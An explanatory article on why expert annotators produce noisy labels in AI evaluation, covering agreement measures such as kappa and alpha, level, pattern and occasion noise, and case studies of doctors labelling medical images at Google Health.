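# Why expert annotators produce noisy labels in AI evaluation: comprehension, consistency and guideline-following

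## What a labelling task demands, and how its errors are measured

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves. A computer can score some results automatically, for instance by running a program the system has written. Where no automatic check exists, evaluators ask people, known as annotators or raters, to assign a label or score to each item, which may be an image, a benchmark question or a chatbot's answer. According to *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), human evaluation is still the primary standard for assessing modern AI systems.

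Evaluators use some labels as an answer key for scoring a model and others as direct verdicts on its output. Errors in either kind carry over into the score. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had 244 crowd workers relabel 2,000 short sentences from an existing benchmark as plausible ("He drinks milk") or implausible ("He drinks apple"), with five workers to a sentence. Noise in the labels, meaning variation between judgements that should be identical, shifted their estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

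Some labelling tasks require only common knowledge, such as that people do not drink apples, but evaluators recruit specialists for medical, legal or engineering questions. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, finds that domain experts are often essential in such fields but that variability persists even among them. One reason is that labelling requires skills that a professional education does not teach.

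### Four skills and four tests

Suppose a company wants to know how often its medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. It collects 100 of the chatbot's answers to patients and hires a doctor to mark each one "flag" or "no flag". Under the written guideline, the doctor should flag an answer if following it could seriously harm a patient, but not merely because it leaves out advice that belongs in a routine check-up. The company then publishes the share of flagged answers as the chatbot's failure rate.

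In one of the answers, the chatbot recommends rest and painkillers to a patient with a sudden, violent headache. To label it well, the doctor needs the domain knowledge that such a headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The doctor also needs comprehension, which means understanding the guideline as its writers intended it. "Serious harm" might cover only harm from the treatment itself, or also harm from a delay in getting to hospital. A doctor who takes the narrower reading will leave the answer unflagged despite knowing how dangerous it is.

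Guideline-following is the skill of applying the guideline even when one's own habits would lead to a different answer. Suppose the chatbot advises a patient with diabetes but leaves out the yearly eye examination. A doctor who has reminded diabetic patients about their eyes for twenty years may well flag the omission, despite knowing that the guideline excludes it. The remaining skill is consistency, which means giving the headache answer the same label on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning.

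Each skill has its own test. Ordinary medical questions test domain knowledge. A quiz on the guideline tests comprehension, provided that each question supplies the medical facts, so that a wrong answer points to a misreading of the rules. To test guideline-following, the evaluator mixes in gold items, whose correct labels the guideline's authors have fixed in advance. To test consistency, the evaluator uses hidden repeats, which are items the doctor has already labelled and sees again without being told.

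A wrong label on a gold item could come from ignorance, misreading, habit or a momentary lapse, so gold items isolate guideline-following only in a doctor who has passed the subject test and the quiz. The gold items also have to include cases like the diabetes answer, where habit and the rule lead to different labels. Easy gold items measure little more than attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators from a university community rated how alike two chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers added pairs of identical responses. The annotators gave the expected 5 in 46 of 48 judgements of these pairs. This rules out careless clicking but doesn't show how well they handled the difficult pairs.

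With hidden repeats, a project pays twice for the same label, but *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this test-retest method as the standard one. Annotators may also recognise a repeated item and copy their earlier answer from memory. The chatbot-similarity study guarded against this by placing at least 12 other items before each repeat and swapping the order of the two responses. A longer gap is safer still. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts before and after their main work.

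A doctor who flags every answer will pass any test of consistency, and so will one who lacks a relevant piece of knowledge. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical expertise labels the claim true both times, and an annotator without that expertise labels it false both times. A test that compared only each annotator's repeated labels would score the two equally.

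### Agreement corrected for chance

Many dataset papers summarise label quality with a different quantity, inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label. The simplest version is the share of items on which their labels match. This share looks high whenever one label is rare. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 tokens (words or parts of words), only about 200 of which belong to passages reporting that a gene was renamed. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens and had none in common, their labels would still match on 98% of the text.

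Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It applies to two annotators who have labelled the same items:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance if each annotator kept the same flagging rate but flagged items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when annotators disagree systematically. For the two annotators in the gene example, kappa is just below zero.

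Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels were paired without regard to the item. With yes-or-no labels a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. With numerical scores researchers can use the squared difference, for which the paper on the software package *krippendorffsalpha* writes out both terms. A 1 against a 5 then weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha has the practical advantage that it accepts any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels.

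Researchers often translate these numbers into words. On the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". James notes that such cut-offs are not universally accepted. They are useful for comparing similar cases, such as two drafts of a guideline that the same annotators test on similar items. They do not justify calling the labels correct, since two doctors who share a misconception can agree perfectly, or ranking one project above another when the projects use different coefficients or have different label frequencies.

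### Two pairs of experts with the same agreement

Agreement coefficients also do not show why annotators disagree. Suppose the company gives its 100 answers to two doctors, A and B. Doctor A flags 40. Doctor B flags 20, all of them among A's 40. The two doctors rank the answers alike and differ only in their threshold, the level of severity at which each starts to flag. They agree on the 20 answers that both flag and the 60 that neither flags, so Pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would flag 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 of the answers and both would pass 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, so Pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

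Doctors C and D label the same 100 answers and share one threshold for flagging them, which 30 of the answers meet. Each doctor flips 11% of the labels at random, through tiredness or misclicks. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804. Each flags 34.4% of the answers on average, so chance agreement is 0.344² + 0.656² = 0.549. Kappa is therefore (0.804 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) = 0.57.

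| | A and B: different thresholds | C and D: random errors (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors flag | 20 | 24.6 |
| Only A, or only C, flags | 20 | 9.8 |
| Only B, or only D, flags | 0 | 9.8 |
| Neither flags | 60 | 55.8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Alpha | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Flagging rates | 40% and 20% | 34% and 34% |
| Agreement with own earlier labels on hidden repeats | 100% | 80% |

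Raw agreement and kappa don't distinguish the two pairs of annotators, but flagging rates do. A flags twice as often as B and is the one who flagged the item in all 20 of their disagreements, whereas the disagreements between C and D split evenly. Hidden repeats confirm the difference, because A and B reproduce all their own labels if they hold their thresholds steady, while C and D contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict each other.

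The example also shows a weakness of verbal cut-offs, because the same labels count as "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by Gwet's AC1, which is 0.66. James recommends AC1 as steadier when one label is much more common than the other. With only 100 items, the 95% confidence interval around kappa runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. James treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two annotators with no missing labels, but they differ slightly for A and B because kappa computes chance agreement from each doctor's own flagging rate and alpha computes it from the pooled labels. Kappa therefore adjusts slightly for the doctors' different thresholds.

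Collecting more labels would greatly reduce the errors from doctors like C and D. If three such doctors labelled every answer independently and the company took the majority vote, the error rate would fall from 11% to 3.4%, and with five doctors it would fall to 1.1%. Voting would not settle the disagreement between A and B, because the result on the 20 contested answers would depend on how many doctors like each of them were on the panel. To settle it, the company has to decide what degree of danger deserves a flag, write that into the guideline with borderline examples, and train both doctors on similar gold items.

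The errors also affect the evaluation differently. Doctor A would report a failure rate of 40% for the chatbot, and doctor B would report 20%. If A graded one company's chatbot and B graded an equally good rival, the rival would appear to fail half as often. C and D would each report about 34%, where the truth is 30%, because there are 70 harmless answers to flag wrongly and only 30 harmful ones to miss. Bonagiri and colleagues try to correct for such habits by estimating how likely each annotator is to give each label at each true level of quality. Their method captures strictness and leniency, but it infers the true level from the annotators' labels, so it cannot determine which of two thresholds the guideline's writers intended.

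Specialists do differ in this way. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), two psychology professors with expertise in stigma and two doctoral students who study it judged whether passages from news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma towards people with mental illness. In the second round of labelling, the three annotators all gave the same label to 62% of the passages. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced one of the three, and the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer flagged 66.7% of the 150 passages in that round, while the two returning annotators flagged 30.0% and 24.7%.

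The published percentages imply that the newcomer and the returning annotator with the lowest flagging rate disagreed on 67 passages, and that the newcomer had flagged 65 of them. This is the same one-sided pattern as with doctors A and B. The two returning annotators disagreed on 46 passages, of which one flagged 27 and the other 19. Harder passages probably don't explain the fall in agreement, because the returning pair agreed about as often as before (68% in the second round, 69% in the third). Everyone on the team knew the subject, but the newcomer used a different threshold for flagging. Hidden repeats would be needed to show whether the newcomer applied that threshold consistently.

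Familiarity with a project's definitions can also affect how often annotators apply a label. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators received the same detailed instructions and judged whether each of 150 passages contained a moralising argument. Two student assistants who had spent a few months on the project flagged 23–24% of the passages, while three researchers with more than a year's experience on it flagged an average of 38%.

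The chatbot-similarity study measured self-consistency, using hidden repeats, and agreement between annotators for the same group of people. When annotators rated how similar two responses were in meaning, they gave the same rating again in 19 of 24 repeats and were never off by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with an alpha of only 0.33 and ratings more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons. For similarity of form, which covers layout and style, they repeated 18 of 24 ratings and alpha was 0.61. Carelessness would have lowered both self-consistency and agreement. Stable differences in what annotators count as "similar in meaning" fit the results better, although 24 repeats are too few for a precise estimate.

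### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy specialist Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave names to these sources of variation in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). In an interview about the book, McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". Bias, by contrast, is the average error, the part that pushes everyone's judgements the same way. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who apply the scheme to cancer treatment, give the arithmetic:

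mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is steady differences between judges, as when one oncologist consistently draws a larger target around tumours than another. Pattern noise is differences in how judges respond to particular cases. Two doctors might flag the same number of chatbot answers overall, while one is stricter on advice about children and the other on advice about painkillers. Occasion noise, which the book treats as part of pattern noise, comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure. Medical researchers have long studied the same things under other names. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* divides noise into intra-rater reliability (one person's consistency over time) and inter-rater reliability (agreement among people).

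In these terms, C and D show occasion noise, and A and B show something close to level noise. Level noise can be detected by comparing flagging rates, and occasion noise by using hidden repeats. If two annotators flag equally often and reproduce their own labels but still disagree in both directions, the remaining disagreement is stable pattern noise. The 27-to-19 split between the two returning annotators in the stigma project could be either pattern or occasion noise, and flagging rates can't be used to tell which.

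With yes-or-no labels, the formula can count a difference in threshold as pattern noise. Kejriwal and colleagues compute level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. A and B average 0.40 and 0.20, so the level noise is 0.10, or 0.01 when squared. The variance between the two doctors' labels, averaged over all 100 answers, is 0.05. The formula therefore assigns the remaining 0.04 to pattern noise, although a difference in threshold explains every disagreement. This happens because the difference affects only the 20 answers that lie between the two thresholds. If the doctors scored severity on a fine scale and A scored every answer higher by the same amount, the whole gap would appear as level noise. With binary labels, the direction of the disagreements is a better guide to the type of noise than the formula.

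Chew and colleagues reach a similar division using the statistics of survey research. Survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. Chew and colleagues split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and fluctuation from one occasion to the next. When an item is ambiguous or misleading, skilled and attentive annotators may all make the same mistake. Agreement measures miss this form of item difficulty entirely, because the annotators agree perfectly.

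### When disagreement is an error

Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in his definition because variation in judgement is sometimes harmless or even desirable. Whether it is unwanted in a labelling project depends on the project's aim. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Annotators following a prescriptive guideline apply its one reading, even if they disagree with it. If the guideline is descriptive, they give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey of opinion.

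The chatbot company's task is prescriptive if it wants doctors to apply its safety policy, and descriptive if it wants to learn how far doctors differ over acceptable risk. In a descriptive task, A's 40 flags and B's 20 would both be correct, since each doctor would have reported a real opinion. A majority vote would discard the differences the company wanted to learn about.

Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under a prescriptive guideline "a call to action", because either the annotators have misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. Kappa is then a useful if noisy measure of quality. Under a descriptive guideline, they argue, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is. In their own experiment, annotators agreed far more when given detailed prescriptive guidelines than when asked for their personal opinions. They do not expect any guideline to cover every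 case, so annotators will still need some personal judgement where there are gaps. They warn more sharply against failing to choose between the two kinds of guideline, because the resulting labels neither record a range of views in an interpretable way nor apply one view consistently.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even in a descriptive task, some disagreement will be error rather than opinion, and that it is hard to tell which without a correct answer to compare against. Hidden repeats help separate the two. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for measuring each annotator's agreement with themselves alongside agreement between annotators. A doctor who holds a minority view will usually express it both times. If a doctor flags an answer on Monday but passes it on Friday, they may have changed their mind, but a lapse is at least as likely.

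The kinds of confusion and their timing offer further evidence. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines a project in which annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. Throughout the project, they most often confused "negative" with "neutral". The researchers regard this as real ambiguity, since Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly, in statements that could be read as neutral fact. But kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches, and in the late batches confusion increased between all the labels. The researchers attribute this to a decline in the labelling process, including annotators who had begun to label without paying close attention. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because harder texts late in the project could also have increased confusion between all the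 labels.

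## Doctors labelling medical images at Google Health

Google Health used doctors' labels to train and test AI systems that detect disease in medical images. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 members of its teams in ophthalmology (eyes), radiology (X-rays and other scans), pathology (tissue samples) and dermatology (skin), and asked each about a time when an annotator's labels had caused concern. Every team reported that labels varied between annotators. In a project on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, one photograph received all four possible risk levels.

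The interviewees were six programme managers, four clinical specialists, an engineer and a user-experience researcher, all from one organisation. The interviews can show how expert labelling goes wrong, but not how often, because the question encouraged interviewees to describe memorable incidents. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar project without the remedies the teams adopted.

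One incident was a failure of comprehension. A programme manager in pathology reviewed a set of finished labels and found that half the annotators had interpreted a question one way and half another. "At least half of our data set was useless," the manager said. As with doctors A and B, a majority vote would not have settled the disagreement. The team concluded that it had to test a guideline before opening the whole job for labelling.

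### Why clinical skill did not transfer directly

A doctor assessing glaucoma in a clinic considers the patient's age, family history, eye pressure, field of vision and earlier visits. Google's annotators had only a single photograph of the retina, and their training had not prepared them to judge an image alone. One clinical specialist told Freeman and colleagues that a diagnosis on so little evidence would be "clinically unacceptable", although an estimate of risk from a photograph can be useful in screening.

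Experienced doctors also tend to form an overall impression instead of working through a checklist. One expert described diagnosing glaucoma as "I know it when I see it". AI developers need separate answers about individual features, to keep annotators consistent and to help explain a model's output. They also need every disease in the image labelled, but some annotators recorded only the most striking one. This makes sense in a clinic, where the severe condition usually determines the treatment, but a model trained on such labels may be worse at detecting mild disease.

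Doctors also bring thresholds from their workplaces. According to Freeman and colleagues, clinicians who screen the public tend to favour sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they correctly identify. Specialists who treat advanced disease may favour specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly identify, because a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment. Either habit can be sensible in its own clinic, but mixing them in one dataset produces the kind of disagreement seen between doctors A and B.

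Specialists can disagree greatly even when they have the full record and a shared guideline. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Concordance in Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma Among Academic Glaucoma Subspecialists*, gave three specialists the histories, photographs, scans and visual-field tests for 464 eyes. Each specialist had at least 20 years' experience, and all three used the same written criteria. One specialist diagnosed glaucoma in 28.7% of the eyes and another in 69.2%. All three agreed on only 30% of the eyes, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.149.

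Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest rate to one specialist's strict threshold. That specialist also thought short-sightedness explained certain changes in very short-sighted eyes, but the others disagreed. The criteria left room for interpretation. One criterion for a "suspect" eye was that the two eyes differed by 0.2 or less on a measure of the optic nerve, and a perfectly symmetrical pair would meet it. The sample was also unusually difficult, because junior doctors had already screened out most healthy eyes.

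Intensive-care doctors show a similar spread on a much simpler task. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. One consultant rated 2 records C, the middle rating, and 6 records E, while another rated 22 records C and 1 record E.

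The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for these models in internal validation, and an average pairwise kappa of 0.255 on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. The lower figure measures agreement between models, not between doctors, and each model was trained on only 60 records. But the models for the two consultants just described were among the best at reproducing their consultant's labels, which suggests that each doctor applied a fairly steady rule and that the rules differed. Hidden repeats would test this directly, and Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to study them.

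A majority vote did not solve the problem. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 out of 1 at predicting which patients would soon leave intensive care alive and which would die. A model trained on the vote of only the consultants with the most reproducible labels scored 0.438. The test counted only the extreme ratings A and E as correct, so it penalised any model that favoured the middle of the scale. The labelling task was also far from normal practice. Intensive-care doctors told the researchers that they usually consider how a patient has changed over several hours, and a single hour's record leaves out much of that context, as a single photograph does in glaucoma.

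### The optometrist and the glaucoma specialists

A clinical specialist in ophthalmology told Freeman and colleagues that the team's best-performing annotator was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. Optometrists test eyesight and check for eye disease, while glaucoma specialists are eye doctors with further training in that disease. The clinical specialist thought that people outside a specialty tend to follow the guideline, whereas experts rely on their gut and tend to disregard it. Some experts, the specialist said, think, "Oh, I know what this is; I don't need to read the guidelines."

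The story is a single anecdote, and Freeman and colleagues give no scores for the optometrist or the specialists. The proposed mechanism is plausible, because a guideline can require an answer that a specialist's training discourages. For example, *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* (Phene, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) describes a project by an overlapping Google team that asked annotators to mark any bleeding at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, whatever its presumed cause. Many of the photographs came from diabetes screening, and diabetes can also cause such bleeding. A specialist who ignored a bleed because it looked diabetic would give the wrong label, even if the medical reasoning was sound.

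Phene and colleagues also publish results for individual annotators. Three glaucoma specialists, three optometrists and four general ophthalmologists judged from each of 411 photographs whether to refer the patient for a full examination. Panels of other glaucoma specialists had set the reference answers. The specialists identified 64%, 53% and 38% of the referable cases, and the optometrists identified 71%, 51% and 29%. Both groups averaged about 50%, and the differences within each profession were much larger than the difference between the two.

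The best optometrist beat the most sensitive specialist on both sensitivity (71% against 64%) and specificity (88% against 86%). The gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the optometrist's sensitivity runs from 59% to 81%. Freeman and colleagues do not say whether this was the optometrist in the interview. The results also can't show that following the guideline explains the optometrist's higher scores, because the team had told annotators to use their "gut feel" for the referral decision.

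In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts*, Murphy, Armitage and colleagues (2025) compared how optometrists and ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The 15 optometrists and 8 ophthalmologists with specialist retinal training each graded 20 photographs using the same written severity scale. The optometrists matched the reference grade 65.3% of the time and the ophthalmologists 63.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accuracy did not correlate with years of experience either. Domain knowledge did appear to help with the most severe grade, which the ophthalmologists identified in 86.7% of cases and the optometrists in 66.7%.

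These results make it plausible that an optometrist could outperform specialists on a labelling task, but they do not show why, because Murphy and colleagues did not measure how closely each group followed the written scale. A direct test would need gold items like the diabetes answer, where habit and the written rule lead to different labels.

### Adapting the task to the annotators

The Google teams put in most of their effort before large-scale labelling began. Typically, an engineer who knew what the model required worked with a clinician whose background was similar to the annotators' to draft the questions and a separate guideline. The guidelines ranged from 2 to 87 pages across projects. They described where one severity level ended and the next began, and included example images.

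They also explained where the images came from. Teams often add diseased images to a dataset so that a model can learn to recognise a rare condition. An annotator who expects the rate of disease in an ordinary clinic may doubt the diagnoses and label too few images as diseased. One radiology team therefore asked its annotators to imagine patients from a region where the condition was relatively common.

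The glaucoma team asked 11 "local" questions about individual features before the "global" question about risk, to replace the overall impression with something more systematic. Phene and colleagues published a guideline with this structure. Most of it concerns the optic disc, which has a hollow centre called the cup and a surrounding rim of nerve tissue. Annotators compared the width of the rim in different places, looked for notches in it, and estimated the ratio of cup to disc to the nearest 0.1. The guideline defined features that doctors might otherwise judge by eye. One side of the rim counted as clearly wider than another only at a ratio of 3:2 or more, and bleeding counted only if it lay within two vessel widths of the disc.

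After answering these questions, the annotator chose one of four risk levels. Phene and colleagues tied each level to a clinical decision, from a follow-up visit in about two years to probable treatment now. This gave doctors a familiar way to judge the thresholds, but it may also have reintroduced some of the differences between clinics, since doctors do not all follow up or treat at the same point.

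The teams also revised the wording of questions. A radiology specialist warned that "How confident are you that [condition] may be present?" could add unpredictable noise. "Can [condition] be ruled out?" was better if the aim was to miss as few cases as possible, because it makes clear which way to lean when in doubt. Another team replaced a choice between "present" and "absent" with levels such as "none", "low", "high" and "likely", after annotators struggled to give a yes-or-no answer from one image. The finer scale lets doctors express doubt, but they have to agree on three thresholds instead of one. Freeman and colleagues do not measure the effect of either change. Controlled experiments on image-labelling instructions provide stronger evidence about wording.

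The draft guideline then went to a small group of trusted annotators. In pathology, three experts tried sample tasks to catch obvious mistakes. A dermatology team held focus groups and ran pilot rounds with a target level of agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If agreement fell short, the team looked at the images with the most disagreement, asked the annotators how they had interpreted the questions, revised the guideline and ran another round. It finalised the guideline once agreement reached the target.

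Under this procedure, a team that finds low agreement looks for faults in the guideline before blaming the annotators. But alpha varies by chance in a small pilot, so a team that keeps repeating the test may eventually pass without much real improvement. Annotators who have discussed the difficult cases with the guideline's writers may also agree because of those discussions rather than the written guideline. Agreement recorded over successive guideline versions is therefore more convincing when new annotators label new items.

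*NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, a recent paper, compares experts' agreement before and after they were given a guideline. Three experts rated the quality of recordings for the remote assessment of Parkinson's disease. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.46 to 0.89 for videos of finger-tapping, from 0.61 to 0.84 for smiling and from 0.64 to 0.90 for speech. The experts saw different videos in the two rounds and had more practice by the second, so the guideline may not explain all of the improvement. But agreement rose in all three tasks, and the experts' knowledge of the disease is unlikely to have changed much between rounds.

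### Testing comprehension and application

Once the guideline was ready, the teams trained a larger group of annotators. Some teams began with a test, such as an online quiz, to check that annotators had read and understood the guideline. The ophthalmology team used the test specifically to check attentiveness, because it had found that clinical experts did not always read carefully.

All four teams used a guideline application test, in which annotators labelled a small set of gold images. Such a test can catch habits that a quiz misses. For example, the published glaucoma guideline says to record "no notch" when a notch lies entirely on the side of the disc nearest the temple, but an annotator who knows this rule might still mark a notch there out of habit.

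The application test also taught annotators. As soon as they submitted their answers, they saw which ones were wrong, what the correct answers were and why. Those who fell below the required accuracy often received more training and took another test on different images. The teams generally excluded people who failed repeatedly from large-scale labelling. Freeman and colleagues also report that annotators retook tests until they scored 100%. Annotators could get a perfect score on the same images by remembering the answers, so passing a test on new images is better evidence that they have learned the rule.

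Annotators may learn more from explanations than from a list of their mistakes. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) studied feedback on difficult cases that either marked an annotator's wrong labels or showed the discussion in which experts had settled the answer. Freeman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that specialists' explanations of their disagreements can help non-specialists. They suggest that better training materials might let some projects use annotators with slightly less expertise.

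Annotators do not always improve steadily with practice and feedback. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that talk to patients, licensed clinicians completed three rounds of practice scoring. They scored too high at first, then overcorrected. The researchers responded with calibration guides and concrete examples, and only two major disagreements remained in the final round. If training had stopped after one round, the clinicians might still have been too generous or too strict. The comparisons after each round included scores from a panel of AI judges, and the clinicians' final scores were meant to check that panel. Because the clinicians were trained partly on their disagreements with the panel, their later agreement with it is less independent as evidence.

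### How high accuracy can hide missed disease

A doctor who passes every test may still label carelessly once the real work begins. One of the four Google teams checked for this by hiding gold images among the ordinary ones. One annotator worked much faster than the others, and their accuracy was not dramatically lower, but their sensitivity was almost zero. The team's investigation indicated that the annotator was probably not paying attention and was answering "no disease" almost every time to complete as many images as possible. The team removed the annotator and discarded the labels.

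The problem did not show up in the accuracy scores because disease was rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gold images show disease. An annotator who always answers "no disease" is right about all 950 healthy images and wrong about all 50 diseased ones. A second annotator examines every image, finds 40 of the diseased ones and wrongly flags 95 of the healthy ones.

| | Always answers "no disease" | Examines every image |
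|---|---|---|
| Diseased images identified | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy images identified | 950 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% |
| Kappa with the gold labels | 0 | 0.39 |

An annotator who labels every image "no disease" can rank first on accuracy. Hidden repeats would not reveal the problem, because the annotator's answers would be consistent. A small gold set might also miss it. If only one of 20 test images showed disease, this annotator would score 95%. The test needs enough diseased images to measure sensitivity separately.

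Working speed is a less dependable warning sign. *Quality Control Challenges in Crowdsourcing Medical Labeling* (Hutson, Kanzheleva and colleagues, 2019) describes what may be the same annotator, who was on average six times faster than the next fastest. But in three other datasets taken together, the researchers found no significant relationship between annotators' average speed and their estimated error rates. In the fast annotator's project, 38 annotators labelled 52,238 eye images with only one label per image, so without the hidden gold images the team would have had no second opinion to compare with that annotator's labels. The other three teams that Freeman and colleagues interviewed did not use hidden gold images during large-scale labelling, mainly because suitable ones were difficult and expensive to obtain, so they may have had similar annotators without noticing.

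Rare findings can also make agreement between careful doctors look better than it is. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) had six clinicians label 100 chest X-rays for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and implants. Overall agreement was "almost perfect", with a kappa of 0.87. The researchers also calculated agreement separately for absent findings, where it was 0.97, and for present findings, where it was only 0.25.

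To see how these figures fit together, suppose two doctors each report a fracture in 4 of 100 X-rays but agree on only one of them. Neither reports a fracture in 93, so they give the same label to 94. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared fractures divided by the total number reported, or 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. Agreement on "no fracture", calculated the same way, is 186 / 192 = 0.97. The version of kappa that Pehrson and colleagues used assumes that two annotators would match half the time by chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88. Cohen's kappa, which takes the rarity of fractures into account, would be only 0.22.

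The average for present findings was low partly because some labels hardly ever applied, and eight of these had a positive agreement of zero. Positive agreement was 0.81 for air trapped under the skin, a more distinctive finding. Experience made no significant difference to overall agreement, although novices and experienced clinicians differed on eight labels. Pehrson and colleagues had the clinicians label the same X-rays again after at least three weeks. The clinicians' positive agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.38, so inconsistency within each person probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

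## Controlled experiments on how instructions are written

Researchers can measure the effect of new wording or an added picture by giving separate groups of annotators different instructions for the same items. The Google teams did not measure this effect. Most participants in the experiments below have no specialist training in the subject, so the results mainly concern comprehension and guideline-following.

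### Longer text and example pictures

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, asked 864 people to outline the surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole surgery. Of these, 156 were full-time employees of four annotation companies. They were professionals because labelling was their job, not because they had medical qualifications. The other 708 were crowdworkers, freelancers who take on small paid tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

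Each annotator received one of three sets of slides. The minimal version described the instruments and the most common situations in 168 words. The extended version used 446 words and added counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as text overlaid on the video. The illustrated version added pictures, captions and rare cases, and ran to 961 words. For each version, four people from each company and four crowdworkers labelled each of 234 frames, for a total of 14,040 labelled images. The researchers answered no questions about the content of the slides.

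They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the annotator's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. An image counted as a severe error if at least one instrument scored 0, for example because the annotator had overlooked it.

The extended text made no significant difference. Compared with the minimal version, severe errors changed by a median of +0.4% across the five workforces (the four companies and the crowdworkers), ranging from a fall of 31.7% to a rise of 14.8%. The illustrated version reduced severe errors in all five, by a median of 33.9% compared with the extended text. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and between annotators, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times as high with the illustrated version as with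 the minimal version (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50).

Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once an annotator had found an instrument, the pictures in the instructions did not significantly improve the outline. They seem to have improved comprehension, helping people recognise what to label rather than trace it more carefully.

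The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the illustrated slides also contained twice as many words as the extended text and covered more rare cases. Each workforce also received the three versions in the same order, at least ten days apart, although new annotators took part each time. The experiment used only one dataset.

Under the same conditions, the professionals' odds of a severe error were 0.09 times the crowdworkers' odds. Pictures also helped the professionals more, reducing their severe errors by a median of 34.4%, against 13.6% for the crowdworkers. Good instructions therefore did not make up for the difference between the workforces. Experience may explain the difference, but the professionals also had more practice on the task itself, since each labelled 72 images and each crowdworker only four. The two groups also used different software. The annotation company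 understand.ai, where Rädsch had worked, supplied the labels and part of the funding.

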